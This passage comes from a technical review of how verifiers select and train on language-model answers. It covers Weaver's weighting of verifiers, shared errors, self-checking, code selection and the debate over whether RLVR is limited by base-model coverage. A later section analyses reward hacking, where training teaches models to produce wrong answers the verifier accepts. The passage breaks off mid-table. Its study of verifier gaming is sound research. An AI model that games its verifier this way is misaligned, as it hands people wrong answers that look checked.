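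The same agreement rates would also fit accuracies of 10%, 30% and 40%. The method therefore has to assume that most of the verifiers are better than chance.

Weaver doesn't assume that a verifier is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, so its calculation is slightly longer:

1. It rescales every verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. It turns the scores into yes-or-no votes, using a threshold chosen with labelled answers to about 1% of the questions. These labels also give an estimate of the share of answers that are right.
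3. It drops verifiers that vote the same way on almost everything. If between 20% and 80% of the answers are right, for example, it keeps only verifiers that accept between 20% and 80% of them.
4. It searches for the true and false positive rates, t and f, that best reproduce how often each verifier accepts and how often each pair votes the same way.
5. For each answer, it starts from the overall odds of being right, multiplies them by t/f for every verifier that accepts and by (1 − t)/(1 − f) for every one that rejects, and returns the answer with the highest odds.

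In the example, the first verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds by 9, while the other two verifiers' rejections together divide them by 3.5, so the first verifier outweighs the other two.

In one comparison, dropping one-sided verifiers raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%, mostly because accuracy on GPQA rose from 52.0% to 72.7%.

### How much of the headroom Weaver recovered

In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question. The questions came from MATH-500, MMLU-Pro, the Diamond subset of GPQA, and the college-level part of the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the share of headroom recovered in brackets.

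| Benchmark | Single answer | Majority vote | Average of ten reward models | Weaver | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.0 | 83.0 (24%) | 75.4 (−13%) | 93.4 (75%) | 98.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9 | 47.4 (12%) | 41.3 (−4%) | 72.1 (77%) | 81.0 |
| MMLU College | 82.6 | 84.1 (11%) | 88.1 (41%) | 94.9 (92%) | 96.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 69.9 | 74.4 (20%) | 71.4 (7%) | 90.2 (92%) | 92.0 |
| Average | 68.4 | 72.2 (16%) | 69.1 (3%) | 87.7 (82%) | 91.9 |

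The 82% is far above most of the shares in earlier sections, but the table exaggerates the benefit of weighting. The averaged reward models were the ten ranked highest on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, not the set Weaver used. Elsewhere the paper reports 85.3% for a plain average, which would be about 72% of the headroom, but it doesn't list the verifiers in that average. If they were Weaver's own verifiers, most of the gain came from using a better set, and weighting added only about ten percentage points to the share of headroom recovered.

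On MATH-500, the main difficulty was knowing which verifier to trust. The best single reward model scored 94.4%, slightly more than Weaver, but identifying it required the test labels. The model ranked first on RewardBench scored only 78.2%, about the same as sampling a single answer. Combining verifiers helped more on GPQA, where the best single reward model scored 58.4% and Weaver scored 72.1%.

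Weaver also needs more labels than the 1% suggests, because Saad-Falcon and colleagues first excluded reward models that did no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions. Its accuracy is uncertain too. For the 70-billion-parameter generator and a fixed voting threshold of 0.5, one table gives an average of 79.0% (about 45% of the headroom) and another gives 87.7% (about 82%). The paper doesn't explain the difference.

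With a smaller generator, Llama 3.1 8B, and verifiers of at most 8 billion parameters, Weaver raised average accuracy from 47.2% to 70.0%. The oracle scored 97.4%, so Weaver recovered 45% of the headroom, compared with 20% for a majority vote. Although this generator was weaker than the larger one, it had a higher oracle bound on all four benchmarks, including 95.2% against 81.0% on GPQA. This is probably because its answers were more varied and so included more lucky guesses, which a verifier can hardly recognise without answering the questions itself.

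The curves that Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted for the larger generator on GPQA imply that the gap between Weaver and the oracle widens as the number of samples grows, contrary to their claim that it narrows. The gap is about 9 points with 16 samples, 14 with 100 and 21 with 1,024, because coverage keeps rising while Weaver levels off at about 67%.

### Errors that verifiers share

Combining verifiers removes only the errors that they don't share. If three verifiers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. This is the chance that all three are right (0.7³ = 34.3%) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%). If they always make the same errors, the vote is still right only 70% of the time.

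Shared errors matter more as the number of verifiers grows. Suppose half of each verifier's errors are independent and the other half are shared, so that all the verifiers misjudge the same 15% of answers.

| Verifiers, each 70% accurate | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.0% | 70% |
| 33 | 99% | 85% | 70% |

The shared errors make almost no difference with three verifiers, but with 33 the independent errors cancel out and the shared ones remain. Adding more verifiers of this kind, however many, would not raise accuracy above 85%. An experiment with three verifiers could make a panel of 33 look much more promising than it is.

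Shared errors also distort Weaver's estimates of accuracy. Two verifiers with identical errors agree on every answer. Under the assumption of independence, that agreement would suggest both were perfect, so Weaver would give a verifier and its copy far too much weight. It would also count their evidence twice when it multiplied the odds.

Real judges do share errors, as Iyengar found on MATH-500. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only about 0.03 between their verifiers' scores. This is lower than we would expect from verifiers that can recognise right answers, even if their errors were independent. If half the answers are right, the votes of two verifiers with 70% accuracy and independent errors have a correlation of 0.16. The low average suggests that many pairs include a verifier with little useful information, but it doesn't show whether the good verifiers fail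 on the same hard questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the shrinking benefit of extra verifiers to shared biases on hard examples.

Combining different models helped more than prompting one model in different ways. On GPQA, the best reward model scored 58.4% with one prompt and 55.3% when its scores from five differently worded prompts were combined. The five most accurate reward models together scored 64.1%. For judges, the figures were 61.1%, 57.2% and 65.2%. On MMLU-Pro, five prompts helped slightly and five models helped much more. These comparisons used test labels to find the best models, so they don't show what someone without labels could achieve.

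### A cheaper verifier trained on Weaver's scores

Running all of Weaver's verifiers on 100 answers to one question takes about 35 exaFLOPs, or 35 billion billion arithmetic operations. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a single model with about 400 million parameters to read a question and an answer and predict Weaver's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. This model fits on one graphics processor, whereas each 70-billion-parameter verifier needed a machine with eight.

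The small model was trained on 80% of each benchmark's questions and tested on the rest. It averaged 86.0% accuracy, while the full Weaver system averaged 87.9% in the same comparison. The small model therefore kept about 90% of Weaver's gain over a single answer. The paper instead reports that it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy, but that figure includes the accuracy of a single answer with no verifier, which is already 78% of Weaver's.

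The small model also needed training questions much like the test questions. When trained on only 5% of each benchmark, it averaged 68.4%, no better than a single answer. A team with a steady supply of similar questions could run Weaver on some of them and use the small model for the rest, but the results are no evidence that the small model would work on an unfamiliar task.

The claimed saving in computation is 99.97%, but the paper's totals of 35.35 and 1.01 exaFLOPs imply 97%. The smaller total probably includes generating the 100 answers, since the small verifier, according to the paper, adds only 0.57% to the computation used to generate them. If so, the saving in verification alone could be close to 99.97%, but the whole system can't use much less computation without generating fewer answers.

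Another way to save computation is to run only one verifier per answer. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) proposes a method that learns from past results which verifier to use. It accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and runs a fully reliable check when the score falls in between. It also runs this check on a few of the confident decisions, chosen at random, because it could not otherwise detect that a verifier had become too lenient.

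### Why selectors need a test on mixed lists

A selector's choice affects the score only when a question has both right and wrong candidates. Suppose that 60% of a benchmark's questions have only right candidates, 20% have only wrong ones and 20% have a mix. A selector that chooses correctly on 60% of the mixed questions scores 72% overall, and one that chooses correctly on 90% of them scores 78%, so a 30-point difference on the mixed questions becomes a 6-point difference overall.

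The share of headroom recovered doesn't have this problem if the baseline is a random pick from the same list. The other lists add the same amount to the scores of the random pick, the selector and the oracle, so that amount cancels out of both the gain and the headroom.

In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) scored selectors only on mixed lists. The generator was Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Korman trained a second model, the inverse model, to write the generator's reasoning given the question and the final answer. A candidate's score is the average log-probability per token that the inverse model assigns to the candidate's reasoning, given the question and the candidate's answer. The score should be high when the reasoning resembles the way the generator reaches right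 answers.

At first the inverse model learned only from correct solutions, and it tended to ignore the answer, probably because the reasoning was so much longer. Korman therefore added a penalty that applies unless the reasoning behind right answers scores clearly higher on average than the reasoning behind wrong answers to the same question. This part of the training also requires mixed lists.

The table gives accuracy on mixed lists of 32 candidates, with the share of headroom above a random pick in brackets. In Countdown, the task is to combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target.

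| Selector | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 56.1 | 63.8 |
| Generator's own log-probability | 75.7 (45%) | 63.1 (−2%) |
| Majority vote | 75.3 (44%) | 75.4 (32%) |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9 (70%) | 69.9 (17%) |
| Inverse model | 96.9 (93%) | 76.5 (35%) |
| Oracle | 100 | 100 |

On Countdown, the selection error fell from 24.7% with a majority vote to 3.1% with the inverse model. Countdown doesn't need a learned verifier, though, because a few lines of code can evaluate the expression and check which numbers it uses. A Countdown answer also contains the whole solution, while a GSM8K answer is a single number that gives little information about the steps used to reach it. On GSM8K, the inverse model's lead over the majority vote is small enough that it could be due to chance.

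The two methods differ more when the GSM8K lists are split by the share of candidates that were right. On the 141 lists where fewer than half were right, the inverse model chose correctly 38.3% of the time and the vote 19.3%. On the other 331 lists, the inverse model scored 92.7% and the vote 99.7%. The inverse model therefore got about 27 more questions right than the vote in the first group and about 23 fewer in the second. Using the inverse model on the first group and the vote on the second would beat either method alone, but splitting the lists exactly this way requires knowing the answers.

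### Models that check their own answers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tested self-verification, in which the generator reviews its own candidate answers. The model rewrites each answer as a formal argument with lemmas and a proof, looks for errors step by step, and compares answers to find where they differ.

With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, self-verification raised average accuracy from 47.2% to 56.8%. The oracle scored 97.4%, so self-verification recovered about 19% of the headroom, almost the same as a majority vote. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it recovered none. Its scores on the four benchmarks average 68.2% (the paper prints 66.9%), compared with 68.4% for a single answer and 91.9% for the oracle. Both Llama models date from 2024, and models trained to reason at length may be better at finding their own mistakes.

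Using a generator's log-probabilities for self-assessment takes less compute, but it was no more reliable in Korman's experiment, where it helped on Countdown but not on GSM8K.

### Choosing programs and patches

Tests and reward models make different kinds of mistakes when they judge code, so they are good candidates for combining. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) removed programs that failed any of the first ten tests, then had a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model rank the rest. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when choosing from lists of 64 programs from Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B. The oracle runs every test, and the vote picks the program that occurs most often.

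| Benchmark | Majority vote | Reward model | Ten tests, then vote | Ten tests, then reward model | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 2.6 | 6.3 | 17.1 | 18.1 | 20.7 |
| HumanEval | 84.2 | 81.4 | 92.5 | 90.1 | 96.0 |
| MBPP | 66.4 | 69.7 | 86.1 | 86.6 | 90.0 |

These results don't include a single-program score, so the share of headroom defined earlier can't be calculated. On CodeContests, the reward model alone closed about 21% of the gap between the majority vote and the oracle, and combining it with the tests closed about 86%. Most of that gain came from the tests, since ten tests followed by a vote closed 80%. On HumanEval, which the reward model hadn't been trained on, using it after the tests was worse than voting.

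The reward model often gave high scores to programs with small errors, such as "/" in place of "//", which changes how Python divides whole numbers. Running the program quickly catches many of these errors. But the ten tests came from the same suite that graded the programs, so this selector had access to part of the oracle. A programmer whose tests matched the grader less closely would probably recover less of the headroom.

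Testing a patch to a whole software project takes much longer, because each attempt may need its own installation of the project. Orlanski and colleagues left such patches to future work. The patch results in earlier sections don't show what share of the headroom a learned verifier can recover either. Brown and colleagues' DeepSeek attempts have an oracle score but no learned selector's score to compare with it. Iyengar used a judge to filter an agent's patches, but the agent had only one attempt per issue, so there was no headroom to recover.

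## Reasoning models trained on verified answers: does the base model's coverage limit them?

A selector leaves the generator unchanged, so the generator still has to produce many samples for every question. Developers can instead use verified answers to train the generator, so that a single sample is right more often. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does this for problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek made the method famous in 2025 with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

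In each round of training, the model writes a group of answers to a problem, often eight, and the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. In GRPO, a common version of the method, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round.

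The model therefore learns only from answers it already produces. Some argue that RLVR only raises single-sample accuracy towards the coverage that the base model (the model before RLVR) reaches with many samples. If that is right, the oracle bound on the base model's samples limits both the trained model and any selector choosing among those samples.

### Where the base model overtakes the trained one

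Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence for the claim in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1. They drew 128 samples per problem on the larger benchmarks and up to 1,024 on small competition sets.

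The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models generally overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 samples. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, two strong trained models led by nearly 30 points at one sample but lost that lead as the number of samples grew.

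Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved after GRPO training, on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 sample | Omni-MATH, 256 samples | MATH-500, 1 sample | MATH-500, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
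| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The trained model's coverage on Omni-MATH fell throughout training, but on MATH-500 it was still higher than the base model's at 256 samples after 150 steps. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six matched or beat the base model's coverage on MATH-500, and three did so on Omni-MATH. The base model's coverage therefore often overtakes the trained model's by 256 samples, but not always.

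The base model's headroom on Omni-MATH was 58.9 points, and 450 steps of training raised single-sample accuracy by 18.1 points, or about 31% of that headroom. On MATH-500 the share was 68%. A selector choosing among 256 base-model samples would have to recover the same shares to match one answer from the trained model. Some of this gain probably comes from better formatting, because the base models saw no worked examples and often formatted their answers badly.

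Less varied output explains only part of the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as that of the base model, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

They also listed which problems each model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about fifty consecutive programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the base model missed.

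Lucky guesses don't seem to account for most of these successes. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found one for five of six problems, and a seventh was unclear.

### Why coverage doesn't strictly limit training

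If training only reweights the base model's answers, multiplying the odds of a right answer by some factor, then an answer with zero probability stays at zero. But a finite number of failures can't show that a probability is zero. If a model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average, 1,024 samples will all fail about 60% of the time.

Training can also turn a tiny probability into a large one. If the base model has a one in 100,000 chance of a right answer per sample, then 256 samples include a right answer only 0.3% of the time. If training multiplies the odds by 100,000, the trained model has a 50% chance with a single sample. The trained model would then far exceed the base model's measured coverage without producing any answer that the base model couldn't.

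Yue and colleagues' test settings excluded the least likely tokens at each step, up to 5% of the total probability. An answer that depends on one of those tokens could never appear in their samples, although the model might produce it under other settings.

Training on one problem can also help with another, because the same parameters produce all the answers. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how this could make new problems solvable. The chance of completing a long chain of reasoning is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a problem has twenty steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, so 256 samples will almost never include a correct answer. If practice on easier problems raises the chance per step to 90%, a single sample succeeds 12% of the time.

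People can reasonably disagree about whether that is a new ability, since the base model could already do each step. Either way, the base model's coverage is a strict limit on the accuracy you can get by selecting from its samples, but not on the accuracy you can get by training it.

### Why training can lose right answers

Perfect reweighting towards right answers would never reduce coverage, because it would raise every chance of success that wasn't already 0 or 1. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* therefore attributes the losses to the small number of answers sampled during training. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, 256 samples have a 92% chance of including a right answer, but a training group of eight has only an 8% chance. Groups without a right answer do nothing to reinforce it, and training on other problems changes the same parameters, which can make it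 even rarer.

The paper tests a remedy in which the model trains normally only on problems that the base model solved at least once in eight attempts. On the other problems, the model is penalized for moving away from the base model. In three training runs, this gave higher single-sample accuracy and higher coverage than ordinary GRPO. The remedy is meant to preserve the base model's rare solutions, and the paper doesn't claim that it adds new ones.

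Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, do nearly the opposite by concentrating training on problems that the model hasn't yet solved. They argue that once the model has given a right answer to a problem in eight samples, its coverage of that problem at 256 samples is already close to 100%, so further training on it can only make the model's answers less varied. This overstates the case a little. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will occasionally get it right in eight samples, but its coverage at 256 is only 72%.

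Their experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 7,500 problems from MATH. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average single-sample accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage at 256 samples fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, coverage on these benchmarks rose above the base model's. The model could learn from these problems because they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and didn't subtract the group's average reward, so training made those answers less likely.

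The full method gives the most weight to problems the model has rarely or never solved. The table compares it with REINFORCE, a standard training algorithm.

| Benchmark | Base, 1 sample | New method, 1 sample | Base, 256 samples | REINFORCE, 256 samples | New method, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
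| Minerva | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The new method kept the base model's coverage while improving single answers, so RLVR doesn't have to reduce coverage. The evidence that the method expands coverage is weaker. On three benchmarks it differs from the base model by less than half a point, and its ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems out of thirty.

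Chen, Zheng and colleagues also followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 samples. The model solved some of them during ordinary training, but more problems dropped out of the solved group than entered it. Some of the new successes could be luck. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time, and could then solve it in the next 256 samples without any training.

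Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes inside a model with about a billion parameters over 13 stages of training on GSM8K. Single-sample accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and coverage at 256 samples rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that training mainly brought out what the model already knew. The coverage figures alone don't establish this, since coverage rose slightly.

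Their more direct evidence comes from probes, small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity to detect mistakes planted in the reasoning. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every stage, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the model's internal representation of mistakes apparently didn't improve. But the model's accuracy had improved by only about three points, so there may have been little change to find.

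*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) suggests, by contrast, that training can add new abilities. It identifies 13 internal features whose measured link with reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end, and interprets them as new reasoning behaviours. This is weak evidence, because a feature can be present but too faint to measure, and a search through many features for ones whose link strengthens will tend to find some.

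### Counting only sound reasoning

Yue and colleagues checked a small number of solutions by hand. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked reasoning on a much larger scale and reached a different conclusion. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample as a success only if both its final answer and its chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. They calculate it with the unbiased coverage formula, but count only the right answers that also have correct reasoning.

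One study compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, on five mathematics benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged the reasoning in each solution several times. Ordinary coverage showed the familiar pattern, in which the base model catches up with the trained model as more samples are drawn and sometimes overtakes it. When solutions counted only if their reasoning was also sound, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 samples. AIME 2025 is the better test because its problems appeared after the base model's training data ended.

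The advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model also found sound solutions quickly, and there was no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics questions and free-form answers were too different from the training problems, which all had whole-number answers.

The result also depends on the judge. Over 1,024 attempts, a judge that only rarely accepts flawed reasoning could still credit the base model with a problem it hadn't solved. If the judge were too harsh on the base model's less tidy solutions, it would undercount the problems the model had solved. Wen and colleagues reported results under three rules, which required one, most or all of the judgements to be favourable, and checked some difficult cases by hand. These steps make a large error less likely, but both AIME sets are small.

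They also prove that rewarding final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning does so 20% of the time, and 30% of the samples are sound. The average reward is then 0.41, with sound samples averaging 0.49 above that and flawed ones 0.21 below. GRPO therefore reinforces sound reasoning on average, although it still rewards a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer.

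The proof assumes that groups are large and contain both right and wrong answers, so it has little bearing on problems the model almost never solves. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but many of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

### Requiring a minimum success rate

Dragoi and colleagues address lucky answers without a judge. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. If G(τ) is this share, then coverage at k samples is

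∫ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) G(τ) dτ,

with the integral running from τ = 0 to τ = 1. Coverage is thus a weighted average of Cover@τ. With one sample, all thresholds count equally. With 256 samples, about 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the model ever succeeds.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on five kinds of mathematics problem and tested on problems that differed from the training set. Before training, the model solved 14.9% of the test problems in at least a fifth of its attempts at each, and 1.1% in at least four fifths. Training with GRPO raised these figures to 22.7% and 12.0%. KL-Cov, a variant designed to keep the model's outputs diverse, raised them to 33.6% and 23.3%.

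On the probability problems, the untrained model led by a wide margin with many samples, as in Yue and colleagues' results. It also did well at thresholds below 1%, but its score fell sharply at 2.5%. Much of its apparent advantage therefore came from problems it solved very rarely.

Those successes can still be useful, because a reliable checker could pick out rare right answers that a majority vote would miss. Cover@τ is more informative for someone who needs dependable single answers, and coverage at a large k for someone who has a good verifier and can draw that many samples.

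### Longer and broader training

Liu, Diao and colleagues' *ProRL* (2025) argues for longer training. According to Wen and colleagues, it suggests that earlier experiments stayed within one subject and stopped before the model had explored much. Wen and colleagues also report that *ProRL* found new reasoning patterns but some loss of coverage. Dragoi and colleagues describe its results as expansion or shrinkage, depending on the subject.

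More training steps alone don't seem to be enough to expand coverage. In experiments by Yue and colleagues and by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, coverage fell as training continued. But both experiments trained repeatedly on the same few thousand mathematics problems, so they don't test longer training on a wide range of subjects.

Programming allows a cleaner comparison because a guess is unlikely to pass the tests. Wen and colleagues cite a report by AceReason-Nemotron's developers that their model, also trained with RLVR, kept a lasting lead over its starting model on LiveCodeBench and had higher coverage at up to 1,024 samples. This conflicts with Yue and colleagues' programming results, which came from other models and training data. Faulty checkers complicate every such comparison because training can teach a model to exploit them.

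### Checking answers or copying an expert

Developers can also train a model to copy solutions from an expert, such as a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had higher coverage than its base model at every number of samples. They take this as evidence that copying can teach a model reasoning that its base model lacked.

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) analyses when checking answers works better than copying expert solutions. The copying method receives n expert solutions, and the checking method receives n of the base model's own solutions with marks. Each solution can use up to H tokens and earns more reward the sooner it reaches the right answer.

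The result requires that the base model's solutions to the same problem vary widely in reward, and that a reasonable share of them do clearly better than that problem's average. Copying can then fall short of the best expert by about H/√n, while a method that uses the marks falls short by at most about H/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. If n grows in proportion to H, the shortfall from copying grows like √H, while the shortfall from using the marks stays roughly constant. The theorem covers only experts whose solutions are statistically close to the base model's, so it doesn't contradict the benefit of copying a much stronger model.

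Setlur and colleagues tested the prediction on MATH with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. For copying, they trained the models on examples that joined several wrong attempts to a final right one. For checking, they used best-of-N with a trained verifier, which matched copying's accuracy with about an eighth of the tokens per question, or with less than a sixth of the training data. Copying was 2.1 points better on problems where the base model's solutions varied least, and best-of-N was 4.7 points better where they varied most. Because they used best-of-N instead of reinforcement learning, which needed too much compute at the larger token budgets, the base model's coverage strictly limited the checking method in these tests.

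## Models that learn to exploit the verifier

Training on verified answers rewards any answer the verifier accepts, including wrong ones. A fixed generator produces some wrong answers that pass by accident, and a selector that keeps sampling until an answer passes will return some of them. A generator that trains on the verifier's decisions can also change so that more of its wrong answers pass. Producing wrong answers that the verifier accepts is called gaming the verifier, or reward hacking.

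Accidental errors can be common even without exploitation. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer. Human experts rechecked some of the accepted answers and judged 28% wrong on problems that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. Incomplete program tests had the same weakness on hard problems.

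### What ideal training would do

For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the original model's probability of giving answer y, and let r(y) be the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0. Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. It then looks for the model π with the highest average, over its own answers, of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define a model

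π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting turns the objective into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term is the same for every π. The divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two models match, so π* is the ideal trained model.

Training multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, e^(1/β)/Z, and that of every rejected answer by 1/Z. If one accepted answer was twice as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards. Accepted answers are therefore right exactly as often as they are under rejection sampling from the original model with the same verifier.

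However, the trained model still gives some answers that the verifier rejects. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the trained model matches rejection sampling only in the limit as the penalty β goes to zero. When β is above zero, a single answer from the trained model is somewhat less accurate than one from rejection sampling, provided that the answers the verifier accepts are right more often than those it rejects. Discarding the trained model's rejected answers removes this difference at any β.

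The table applies these formulas to a problem that the original model solves 20% of the time, with tests that accept every correct program and 5% of incorrect ones.

| Penalty β | Accepted | Accuracy | False positive rate | Share of accepted that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24% | 20% | 5% | 17% |
| 1 | 46% | 38% | 13% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 58% | 28% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 82% | 89% | 17% |
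| 0.1 | 100% | 83% | 99.9% | 17% |

The false positive rate rises from 5% to almost 100%, although the tests haven't changed and the model has learned no new mistakes. Training has removed the wrong programs that failed the tests, so nearly all the remaining wrong ones pass. A false positive rate measured before training can therefore be very far off for the trained model.

Ideal training doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are wrong on each prompt, but it can still raise that share across a benchmark. Suppose the same tests check an easy problem, which the model solves 90% of the time, and a hard one, which it solves 2% of the time. Before training, about 6% of all accepted programs are wrong, because most accepted programs come from the easy problem. After ideal training with a tiny penalty, both problems contribute equal numbers of accepted programs, and the share is 36%.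 *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) therefore averages the share over prompts instead of pooling the answers, so that a rise indicates a departure from ideal training.

### How real training can do worse

A real model can't represent every distribution, so training may have to choose between approximations to the ideal. In Dymetman's example, the verifier accepts three of five possible answers. The original model gives those three answers 10%, 22% and 18% of the time. One candidate model nearly keeps their proportions and passes 93% of the time. Another gives the third answer 88% of the time and passes 98% of the time. If β is below about 0.06, the second model scores higher on the objective, because the extra passes outweigh the penalty.

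If that third answer is a false positive and the other two are right, accuracy is 32% for the original model, 64% for rejection sampling, 60% for the first candidate and 10% for the second. Training that produced the second candidate would then have raised the pass rate from 50% to 98% while lowering accuracy from 32% to 10%.

The usual training steps also favour answers that are already likely. Li and colleagues show that without a penalty, training widens the gap in likelihood between two equally rewarded answers. This helps if the most likely accepted answer is right and hurts if it is wrong.

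Because prompts share parameters, errors can also spread between them. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a certain wrong answer on every prompt, and the verifier accepts it on a share u of them. If the model's overall pass rate is V, the wrong answer's reward minus the average is 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where the verifier rejects it. The average push on that answer is

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

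Training therefore encourages a mistake that the verifier accepts on almost every prompt and discourages one that it accepts on only a few. As the pass rate rises, training may start to discourage a mistake that it encouraged earlier. This calculation leaves out other interactions between prompts, which Li and colleagues found to be about as large as the ones it includes.

In one experiment, a tiny language model learned 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem, so the number of wrong answers it would accept was fixed. The experiment varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, 2.5% were wrong when every problem had a different wrong answer, and 16% were wrong when all 64 shared one. True accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84%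 in the second.

The effect of sharing almost disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model, which supports the explanation. The size of the increase is much less certain. When all 64 problems shared an error, the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the end of training ranged from 2% to 56% across the ten runs. Tripling the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, raised the average to more than 70%. Li and colleagues also planted the errors in the original model, so the experiment doesn't show how readily a large model would find such errors on its own.

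### One degraded verifier, used for selection and training

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) used the same damaged verifiers to select answers and to train a model. Both experiments used OLMo-2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and questions from GSM8K. Hou tested selection on 32 sampled answers to each of 512 questions. The training ran for 80 steps of GRPO, after which Hou used the correct grader to score one answer to each of the 1,319 test questions.

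Some verifiers reversed a fixed share of the correct grader's verdicts, and another checked only whether an answer had the required format. The table gives accuracy, with the share of the possible gain in brackets. For selection, this is the share of headroom recovered. For training, it is the model's gain as a share of the gain from training with the correct grader, and the two figures come from separate runs.

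| Verifier | Best of 32 | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.9% | 18.3% |
| Correct grader | 77.2% (100%) | 44.4% (100%) |
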